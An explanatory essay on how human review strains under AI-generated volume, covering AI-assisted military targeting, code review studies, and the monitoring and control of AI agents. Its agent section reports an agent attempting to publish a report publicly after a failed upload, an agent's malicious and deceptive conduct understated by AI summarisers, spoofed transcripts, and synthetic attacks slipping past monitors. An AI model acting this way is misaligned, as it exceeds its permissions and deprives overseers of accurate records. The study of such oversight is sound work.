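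Both accounts can be right. The record was out of date years before Maven processed it, so the school could have looked like a military site even if no AI system made a mistake. But staff who assumed the data were sound because there was no warning made an omission error, a form of automation bias.

Longer checks would not necessarily have helped. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, military experts said that reviewers who had only the old information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. To find the mistake, someone had to compare a current satellite photograph with an older one, and the experts did not know whether anyone had asked for that comparison. An analyst who spent an hour on the old file instead of a minute could have approved it with more confidence. Vetting targets years in advance has the same weakness, because it gives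 reviewers more time but buildings can change use after the review.

The military had also cut the staff who looked for such mistakes. Erfan reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. In an eight-hour shift, one person could have spent 29 seconds on each of the 1,000 targets, and ten people less than five minutes on each. Even the original team would therefore have had to start early or choose which targets to check. It could sensibly have chosen sites close to civilian buildings, and the school was less than 100 yards from the base.

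After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people missed. This automated reviewer can cover every target, but it can't use a note in a database that Maven doesn't reach, so connecting the analyst's 2019 record to the main system matters as much as the new function. A simpler safeguard would be a rule that blocks any target until someone has compared recent images with old ones. Software could enforce the rule for all 13,000 targets. The comparison would catch a military building that has visibly become a school, but not one that looks the same from above.

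The public still doesn't know how the Minab site got onto the target list, who approved it, how long they had or what images they saw. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), but the recommendation may have repeated an entry that people had made years earlier. David Petraeus, a retired US general, told a conference in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may not have been able to recognise the mistake.

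### Somalia before and after Maven

One disputed strike can't show whether AI makes targeting more or less accurate overall. In a study for Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths in war, Shabibi looked for a pattern in Somalia. The number of US strikes that used Maven is classified, but the software reached a US special forces base there in December 2017, so he compared civilian harm before and after that date. He reports that harm increased and that there is no evidence Maven reduced it.

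Airwars builds its records from local reports and official statements. It rates an incident "fair" if two or more credible sources support the claim of civilian harm, as The Intercept (2020) explains. This lets it count deaths that the military doesn't acknowledge. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions have killed between 91 and 167 civilians there since 2007, while the US military has confirmed five deaths.

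The comparison has an obvious rival explanation. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, according to The Intercept (2019). Looser rules could have raised civilian deaths without any AI. Nor can outsiders tell which of the later strikes used Maven. The military itself may be unable to: a spokesperson said it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes, as reported in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026)

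The small number of actions also limits what a study could detect. Airwars lists 302 declared US actions in Somalia and 37 incidents of civilian deaths that it rates "fair" or that the military has confirmed, roughly one for every eight actions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase in that rate, a study would need more than 500 actions in each of the two periods it compared. Detecting a doubling would take about 150 in each, or 300 in total, which is nearly all the declared actions on the list.

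The study therefore gives good reason to doubt claims that early Maven made strikes safer, but it can't show that Maven caused the additional harm. The results may not indicate whether Maven makes strikes in Iran safer or more harmful, because the early software mainly detected objects in video, whereas the present system also helps to rank targets and choose weapons.

### Does approval still stop bad strikes?

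CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Cukor gives the best argument for this: if people used to spend nearly all their time collecting data, software can save most of that time without changing the part of the work that needs judgement. An analyst who can see every source on one screen may also notice a contradiction that they couldn't see when the sources were on separate terminals.

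Critics think human approval is becoming a formality. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence. He added that one design flaw can have outsized effects because software now does so much of the work of combining intelligence into recommendations.

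Neither side has published an error rate. CSIS infers rigour from what the program lets users do, which doesn't show what they do when 1,000 targets are due in a day. Feldstein gives no measured checking times. The officials' account of Minab supports the critics, at least for the opening day, since it describes less time, fewer specialist reviewers and misplaced trust in the software. But overwhelmed crews also made deadly mistakes before AI. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that in his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He warned that AI that merely copies existing military tasks could produce such errors faster.

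The military doesn't need to strike a building as quickly as a mobile missile launcher, which may be gone in ten minutes. Commanders could limit how many fixed sites they approve each day and lose little, unless the delay lets the enemy empty the building or use it to strike back. According to an Axios report cited by O'Connor, Cooper had told the White House by July that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, which suggests that at least some of them could have waited for a second review.

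Investigators would need a log for each target to find out whether human approval is still an effective check. The log would show whether software or a person proposed the target, when reviewers opened and closed the file, which sources they consulted and how old the newest image was. Reviewers should also log the targets they reject, with reasons. Investigators could use these logs to identify reviews that were too short or used outdated data, but not to tell whether the reviewer was paying attention. Rules that require human judgement over weapons are very hard to enforce without such records.

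An exercise with planted errors could test attention directly. The organisers could hide among the targets 100 former military sites that are now schools or clinics, then have comparable teams work through the list at different speeds, with and without Maven. If the teams using Maven caught 80% of the hidden sites at both 100 and 1,000 targets a day, that would strongly support CSIS. A fall to 60% at the faster pace would support Feldstein, and with 100 hidden sites it would be too large to dismiss as chance.

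Real strikes also need to be checked afterwards, and Lewis considers this more important than whether a person or a machine made the decision. If the military investigated civilian harm consistently and matched the results to the logs, it could compare error rates for long and short reviews, and for strikes with and without AI. It would have to account for urgent targets, which get shorter reviews and may be riskier anyway. Publishing the Minab inquiry would show whether anyone who approved that target had the time and information to recognise a school.

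## Code review in companies and open-source projects

Software companies already keep many of the review records that outsiders lack for air strikes. When a programmer submits a pull request, the system logs who wrote it, who approved it, when, and with what comments. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used such logs to follow a company with several hundred engineers through 28 months in which AI came to write most of its code.

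In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests merged (accepted into the shared code) per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

Early adopters of AI were already far more productive than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would be misleading. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's monthly output before and after adopting AI, then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If a developer's output rises by 30% while those colleagues' output rises by 10%, the estimated effect of AI is about 18% (1.30/1.10 ≈ 1.18). This assumes that both would have followed the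 same trend without AI. Trends before adoption support the assumption, but it would fail if keen developers also changed other habits in the month they adopted AI.

Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues estimate that each developer's own use of AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and they can't tell how much of it AI caused. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% to 18% after adoption, neither statistically significant at the usual level. The uncertainty about causes matters less for review, because someone has to check the additional code whatever produced it.

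### Where the reviews went

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. If checking time is proportional to length, the load on each reviewer grew about 3.6-fold.

The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Reviews by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%. These percentages hide the growth in volume. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were 310 in April 2026, which gives roughly these numbers:

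| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and left a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, an increase slightly larger than the growth in the number of reviewers. But the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. Between 16% and 32% of all pull requests had an automated review and no human one.

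A reviewer who approves code without commenting may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, especially if an AI tool had already prompted the author to fix the obvious mistakes. Even before the surge, half of all pull requests were approved without comment. A test with planted faults could show how many of these approvals followed a careful reading.

An overloaded organisation has to let work wait longer, spend less time on each item or review a smaller share of items, and this one mainly reviewed a smaller share. At the worst point in 2025, one pull request in ten took longer than about 66 hours from the first saved change to the end of the process. That figure fell again in early 2026, but for pull requests with a written human review it was still about 73 hours, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall delay shrank because more changes bypassed careful review.

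When people did review changes, they gave AI-written ones at least as much attention as human-written ones. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge.

### What the stable revert rate shows

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one broke something. Reverts did not rise as a share of pull requests, and company-wide the share fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same part of the code. If thinner review had let through many more changes that visibly broke the product, programmers would have had to revert many of them within days, so the stable revert rate is good evidence against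 a sudden drop in quality.

It doesn't show that human review was unnecessary. People still reviewed two-thirds of the changes, and AI tools reviewed most of the others. The company may also have let the safest changes skip human review. If so, the riskier changes might have fared much worse without it.

Revert counts also include only the faults that somebody notices and chooses to undo. In 10,000 pull requests, a fall in human review from 89% to 68% means that 2,100 more go without human review. If reviewers would have caught a fault in 2% of those, 42 more faults get through. If programmers revert one faulty change in ten, the company sees about four more reverts. Nobody would notice four more in a normal total of 100, which can easily vary by ten through chance alone. A security hole that no one discovers for three years would not appear in the figures.

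Programmers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of a revert, and AI makes such repairs easier. This may have happened here, since He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised the number of bug fixes per developer 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests of all kinds. They had no data from the company's issue tracker, so the extra fixes could have dealt with old bugs that developers finally had time for, which would be a benefit of AI, or with new bugs that AI had introduced, which would be a harm from weaker checking. The revert rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

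### Slower review at hundreds of firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied far more companies and found a different response to the same pressure. They used records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams, to compare firms before and after they adopted AI coding tools. The date of adoption depends partly on how long a firm takes over security checks, legal approval and trials, which has little to do with how fast the firm is growing.

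The August version of the paper covers 718 firms, with data to March 2026. A November update covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, with data to August 2026, according to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, a newsletter essay. The estimated effects of adopting AI agents grew between the two versions:

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
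| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | No significant change, at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline significance |

The newer estimate for finished tasks is above the plausible range given in the older version. The samples differ, so this may not be a real improvement, but firms could also be getting better at turning extra code into finished work.

Woodruff reports that in the November version the time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%, and comments per change rose by 38.6%. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms' coding labour fell by 22.7% while their review labour rose by 43.4%. Because the number of pull requests rose by 35.7%, review labour per pull request rose by only about 6%, and review labour per line of code stayed almost exactly the same. Although 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing.

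These firms accepted longer waits and kept reviewing the same share of changes, whereas the company that He and colleagues studied let many changes through without human review. The difference in volume may explain much of this contrast. A firm can handle a third more pull requests by moving some programmers to review, but it can't easily handle three times as many that way. That company also measured success by merged pull requests, which gave people a reason to approve them quickly. If volume is the main cause, the firms in the larger study could start skipping reviews as their agents produce more.

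Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most overloaded teams approve changes without really reading them, but withdrew the claim after reading the update. He now sees the bottleneck as a safeguard that works. In his view, far more code arrives but only a little more reaches customers because reviewers send back the rest. The increase in comments fits this view, as does the August version's finding that a larger share of changes needed revision. A queue alone would not explain the gap, because a stable queue delays work without reducing the amount that eventually gets through. But some of the extra code may have been of little use, and some may still have been waiting when the data ended.

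Hiring more reviewers would help only slowly. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code. The number of reviewers in the load formula is therefore the number of people who understand that part of the system, which new employees need time to learn.

Another study suggests how strongly such bottlenecks can limit the benefit of AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula with that elasticity, and with the two inputs equally important at the start:

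output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is AI effort and H is human effort, each equal to 1 before the change. If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. The formula assumes equal weights, and human effort includes design and testing as well as review, but the formula shows why faster coding soon adds little to output if people's part of the work doesn't speed up.

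This gives companies a strong reason to cut human review. In a simulation from the November update, described by Woodruff, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review keeps its present pace, and by 341.4% if it speeds up as much as coding does. A company can speed up review with smaller changes, better tests and tools that make code easier to understand. It can also let software approve more changes automatically. Both would shorten the time to approval, so a manager who tracks only that time couldn't tell whether human review had improved or been removed.

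### Public code on GitHub

Companies choose who may submit code, but many open-source projects on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, accept pull requests from anyone. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. The people who maintain a project can read and merge a change without recording a review, so they may have looked at some of the 61%. Some of the other 39% may have been reviewed only by agents.

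*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agent-written changes get reviews less often than human-written ones, but that the gap is narrowing. Agent-written changes also merged faster in every month of the study, while at the company in the 28-month study they took longer to merge. Both results can be right because the company study compared changes of similar size by the same author, whereas the GitHub figures mix many kinds of projects and changes, including ones that merged quickly because nobody reviewed them.

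AI review was still rare on GitHub in 2025 but grew very fast. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found at least one AI review on 8.8% of the 2.83 million agent-written pull requests it identified. The number rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to roughly 80,000 in the third. In 84% of the AI-reviewed cases, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. Models tend to share mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer, so many of these reviews probably added less protection than a different product's review would have.

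Bodkin and colleagues measured how many review comments people wrote per line of code in leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. Code output had risen and human comments per line had fallen. Code with signs of AI use got fewer comments per line than other code, and code from accounts that run fleets of agents got far fewer still.

The gap between AI-assisted and other code disappears if each contributor counts equally, however much they submit. In an invented example, nine people each submit 1,000 lines and get ten comments, while a tenth submits 91,000 lines and gets 91. Their combined code gets 1.8 comments per 1,000 lines, but the average of their individual rates is 9.1 per 1,000, because nine of the ten people have a rate of ten.

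The first figure describes how much scrutiny the code as a whole received, which matters to anyone who runs the software. The second suggests that reviewers don't neglect people just because they use AI. The fleet accounts remain far below everyone else even with the second method, as one would expect if volume is the main problem. But comments per line are a rough measure, because a thousand lines of repetitive generated code may need only one comment, and an attentive reviewer may have nothing to say.

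### Teams that drop human review and teams that require it

The software company StrongDM gives its agents the instruction "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Guidelines from Debian, a free operating system, and OWASP, a software-security organisation, require human review of every pull request. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes this dispute and reports what reviewers said about their experience. The researchers interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 others.

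Some of the answers support those who would drop human review. Of the developers who could compare their work with the time before AI, 47% said they more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. One interviewee said of authors in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Authors also more often failed to explain their changes. If human review has become nominal under these conditions, it delays the work without making it safer.

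In other answers, 54% of the developers said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the immediate problem but would have broken the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed only after merging it. Defenders of human review can argue that recognising this mistake takes knowledge of the product, but their opponents can reply that human review didn't stop it.

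The dispute depends largely on what review is for. If its purpose is to catch faults, a team can plant faults in the code and keep whichever reviewer, human or AI, finds more of them for the time and money spent. But one interviewee called code review his main way of understanding what was happening in the product, and hesitated to automate it for that reason. An AI reviewer can't provide that understanding, however accurate it is. Losing it would matter most when something breaks and the AI can't repair it, because the team would then need someone who knows how the code works.

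Requiring human review for all code, or for none, also ignores how much harm a fault could do. Skipping human review is much safer for the layout of an internal web page than for code that handles passwords or payments.

Most developers in the survey were somewhere in between, and 71% said their reviews had shifted towards design and intent, with AI handling more of the small errors. They most often ranked self-review among the two most helpful practices, meaning that authors check their own code, by hand or with AI, before asking anyone else to look at it. This limits what reaches other reviewers and leaves the extra work with the person who creates it. It also discourages people from submitting code they haven't read, but only if somebody checks that they did the review.

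AI tools had not solved the problem of volume. Most users said the tools made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%), but developers who used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up than those who didn't. Newman and colleagues suggest that heavy loads lead people to adopt AI, which is more plausible than AI causing the difficulty. The survey therefore can't show how much harder it would be to keep up without the tools. Only 9% of those invited gave usable answers, and people with strong feelings about review may have been more likely to reply.

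### When anyone can submit

Open-source projects can't tell strangers to run fewer agents. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, have ended their bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting security flaws. The developer blog NativeFirst lists the closure among the signs of a "tragedy of the commons" caused by AI-generated code. In such a tragedy, each person gains by using a shared resource, here the maintainers' time, that all of them together exhaust.

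A bounty makes the problem worse because it rewards guessing. In a hypothetical case where the reward is $500 and an AI-written report has a one in 100 chance of earning it, each report is worth $5 on average to the sender. If a report takes a minute to produce and an hour to check, one person can create 60 hours of checking in an hour. A small team can't keep up by working harder because reports take so much longer to check than to write.

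Ending the payments removes the incentive to submit guesses, but it also removes the reward for people who spend weeks looking for real flaws. A refundable deposit would be better targeted, since honest researchers would get their money back and people who send hundreds of bad reports would lose a lot. But it would deter beginners and people with little money, and someone would still have to decide which reports were made in good faith. Ending the payments takes less work than running a deposit scheme, which matters to a project with few maintainers.

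Other projects have considered limiting contributions directly. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), a study of how open-source projects govern AI contributions, cites a petition to ban pull requests generated by language models from Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs. A ban would reduce the review load if people obeyed it, but maintainers can't reliably tell whether a person or a model wrote a piece of code. A limit on the number or size of open pull requests from each newcomer would be easier to enforce and would also stop floods of bad human-written code.

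### The missing outcomes

Both company studies found that AI increases the amount of code faster than the capacity to review it, and neither found a sudden drop in quality. Woodruff found no significant change in bug reports per developer at the 655 firms, but these cover only the faults developers find. Neither study has data on outages, and the company with 802 developers also supplied none on how easy its code is to maintain. The GitHub studies mostly count reviews and comments. Nobody has therefore shown how many serious failures human review prevents at present volumes, or how many an AI reviewer would prevent instead.

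A company could measure this with an experiment. After the automated review, it would randomly assign half of its low-risk changes to human review as well, merge the others directly, and trace every later outage and security flaw to the change that caused it. If 0.5% of the human-reviewed changes and 0.75% of the others caused a serious problem, the company would need about 15,600 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company in the 28-month study averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month. If a third of them were low-risk enough to include, it could collect the required number in just over a year, though some faults would take longer to appear.

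The experiment should also record how long each failure takes to fix. If unreviewed code fails no more often than reviewed code but takes three times as long to fix, the company has lost some of the understanding that review used to provide. Comprehension audits could detect that loss before a failure forces someone to read the code for the first time.

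## Reviewing the actions of AI agents

An AI agent can delete a database or send an email before anyone has reviewed the action, whereas a pull request takes effect only when someone merges it. Some mistakes, such as leaking a password, also can't be undone the way a bad code change can. One task can take thousands of steps, so even rare mistakes add up. If one step in 10,000 does serious damage, a task of 2,000 steps has an 18% chance of including at least one such step.

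A sequence of actions may also be harmful even if no single step is. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Uploading to that site is routine for public code, so a reviewer who saw only the command might have allowed it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long-running work had more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

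Anthropic and OpenAI have offered coding agents that ask the user to approve individual actions. Both companies now also use software that checks actions and refers a few to people. Investigators and safety staff read logs afterwards, when they can see the whole sequence of actions but can no longer prevent it.

### Approving each action

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of these requests. By August the company's figure was 97%. The rise could mean that users had become less attentive or that Claude's requests had become safer.

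Anthropic therefore tested attention with planted commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that judges each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The published counts imply this overlap:

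| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the testers and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than the classifier alone, because the testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed.

They also got worse as a session went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Regular breaks might slow this decline, but even the early rate is poor.

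The testers weren't working on their own projects, and developers protecting their own files would probably be more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its product can run with fewer interruptions. But people would have to do more than six times as well as these testers to match the classifier.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those using the classifier contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. These figures cover only flagged sessions, an AI model graded the harm, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

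Many users had already stopped reviewing individual commands. In June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had rules that allowed all or nearly all commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For these users, automated review replaces very little human review.

People seem to give plans more attention. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, and an agent can depart from an approved plan. Even so, deciding on one plan is a better use of attention than deciding on 50 commands, especially if software then checks whether each command fits the plan.

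### Letting software choose what people see

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. In Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, OpenAI gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions:

- 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no approval.
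- 720 would cross its boundary, so a separate AI agent reviews them.
- That agent approves 713 and denies seven.
- After four of the denials, Codex finds a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stops and asks the user.

With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 requests, which would take six hours at 30 seconds each. The user could spend ten minutes on each of the three remaining questions and finish in half an hour. Dangerous actions should also be more common among those three than among the 720. This may help the user catch them, because people in visual-search experiments missed fewer targets when targets were common.

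The sandbox removes far more actions from review than the reviewing agent does. People can review its boundary once, as they would a specification, instead of checking every action inside it. But they have to draw the boundary carefully. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, warns that the reviewing agent sees only requests to cross the boundary, and that broad exceptions, such as one for all Python commands, can remove it.

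The user isn't asked about the 713 approved actions, so a wrong approval may go unnoticed. Automated monitors can miss misconduct, and random checks of approved actions would rarely find a serious case, but testers can plant attacks and measure how many get through. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work to test Anthropic's classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

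Anthropic uses similar monitoring on the agents that do its own work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measures of this oversight. According to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that a system that checks actions before they happen had blocked about one in 47,000, or nearly 700 a day.

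A second system examines completed work. Every week it flags about 100,000 transcripts (records of what agents did) for further checks, and about 50 with the highest priority go to people. At ten minutes per transcript, one person could read those 50 in about a day, but reading all 100,000 would occupy more than 400 full-time staff.

People can therefore read those 50 carefully, but the result depends almost entirely on how well the software ranks the rest. Anthropic could test the ranking by having people read a random sample of 300 of the other flagged transcripts, which would take about 50 hours. Even if they found no serious cases in the sample, up to about 1,000 could remain among the 99,950. And if staff have time to read only 50 transcripts a week, most of those that need attention will go unread in a week when there are 500.

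Monitoring also needs computing power. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models.

### Stopping an agent without reviewing it first

A person can stop an agent without understanding everything it has done. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Staff can stop a job first and investigate afterwards. An unnecessary stop causes only some delay, so they can act on much weaker evidence than they would need to prove misconduct.

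The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop, not from the first harmful action. If a monitor takes an hour to raise the alarm, cutting the 35 seconds to five would make almost no difference. In 35 seconds, one agent running at 103 tokens a second, the speed of Claude Fable 5.2, could write about 2,700 words, enough for many commands. Stopping the output also can't restore deleted data, and it may not end a program that the agent has already started.

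Stopping an agent quickly therefore works best against damage that builds up gradually. To prevent damage from a single irreversible action, a company has to limit the agent's access in advance. Limiting access becomes harder as agents do more useful work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

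### Reading the record afterwards

METR, an independent AI evaluator, examined the records of OpenAI's agents after a July 2026 security incident involving the agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, summarises the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The investigation covered about 1,200 agents over the seven days that OpenAI had defined as the incident period.

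Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to an extract from the full report on beSpacific (2026). The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. If all three investigators had only read messages for eight hours on each of those days, they would have had about seven seconds per message and no time to review the agents' reasoning or commands.

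The investigators therefore had AI models read transcripts and write up their findings, then followed up on important points. OpenAI paid for the tokens this used, worth about $400,000 at public prices. The investigators mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the incident.

In one case, the AI's account did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI to review that behaviour, it said the first account might have overstated the problem. Both AIs had understated it, though the investigators found no specific evidence that either did so on purpose. Investigators can use AI to find important passages, but they should read those passages themselves before accepting the AI's interpretation. A model from another developer could provide a more independent second reading, although models from different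 companies also share some errors.

The records may be unreliable. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Companies should therefore keep a separate log that agents can't alter.

Investigators also need to know what to look for. Transluce, an AI research organisation, built a tool called Docent for searching large collections of transcripts. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann (2025) explained that a user describes a behaviour in ordinary language, and Docent turns the description into detailed rules for deciding whether each transcript contains that behaviour. Experts can then check one set of rules instead of reading thousands of transcripts. The rules find only behaviours that someone has thought to define, a limitation they share with the triggers in particle physics.

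### When AI leads the work

Monitors look for dangerous actions, but an agent can also produce a harmless-looking experiment that nobody understands. This matters more as agents take over larger parts of research. Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, with people supervising, correcting and approving. The share was less than 1% in February, according to IT之家. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

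The estimate is largely AI output. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, messages and documents and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work was automated. IT之家's summary doesn't mention any human check of these ratings. Having people rate a sample would show whether Claude overstates its own role or counts light supervision as closer collaboration.

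Outsiders can do little to check such claims. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did this to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers.

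The pressure on reviewers is easier to see in code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If review time is proportional to the length of the code, a reviewer who spent an hour a day on one engineer's code in 2024 would have needed eight hours a day in that quarter.

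In one report, Anthropic expects people to stop writing code once Claude's is as good as theirs, and warns that human review will become the bottleneck. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the report describes human code review as a bottleneck already. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed code change before it is merged. In a retrospective test, these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's chatbot website. That makes them a useful addition to human review, though they would have missed most of those bugs.

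### Testing whether anyone understands

In the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, auditors would question staff about a "contribution", such as a completed experiment or a change in how the company trains its models. A contribution can include hundreds of agent runs, so auditors would have far fewer contributions than actions to review.

Auditors would choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or show signs of weak review. They would prepare in secret, then give the team short notice. For every important aspect, at least one person would have to answer adequately without AI help. The team would need to thoroughly understand the design, the software's behaviour and the process, but would not have to explain the inner workings of an AI model that nobody yet understands.

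| Grade | What the auditors found | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Adequate understanding of everything examined | Work continues |
| Conditional pass | A gap in a less important area, or one left by departing staff | The team must close the gap by a deadline |
| Failure | A serious gap in an important area | Work on the contribution and any release that depends on it stop until auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap |

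The work would also stop if the meeting were not held in time. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's right to release anything and require it to withdraw affected releases. A team could appeal, but the restrictions would stay in place during the appeal.

The proposed trial consists of 22 audits over three months. It would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time (roughly 45 per audit) and 150 hours of staff time (roughly seven per audit). A large AI company could easily spare the staff time. Finding auditors may be harder, because few independent organisations have the expertise, and those that do often depend on the companies for access.

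Coverage is a bigger weakness. If a company passed all 22 audits and the auditors had chosen them at random, its true failure rate could still be as high as 13%. At that rate, nobody would adequately understand about 130 of every 1,000 contributions. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if the failure rate is 5%, auditors need 90 audits to have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At 45 hours each, those audits would occupy about eight full-time auditors for three months. If auditors recognised only half the failures, they would need about twice as many audits.

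Estimating a failure rate doesn't have to take more audits as contributions increase, but each audit could take longer. An auditor may have little more than a week to understand work that hundreds of agents produced. Bodkin and colleagues allow auditors to use AI while they prepare, provided they understand the work well enough to question the team on their own. If contributions keep growing, auditors could end up relying on AI summaries as much as the people they audit do.

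In the proposed trial, which no company has yet run, auditors would grade separately and should agree at least 90% of the time. But agreement doesn't show that their grades are right. Bodkin and colleagues also acknowledge that a trial with no failures could mean either that staff understand their work or that the audits don't detect ignorance.

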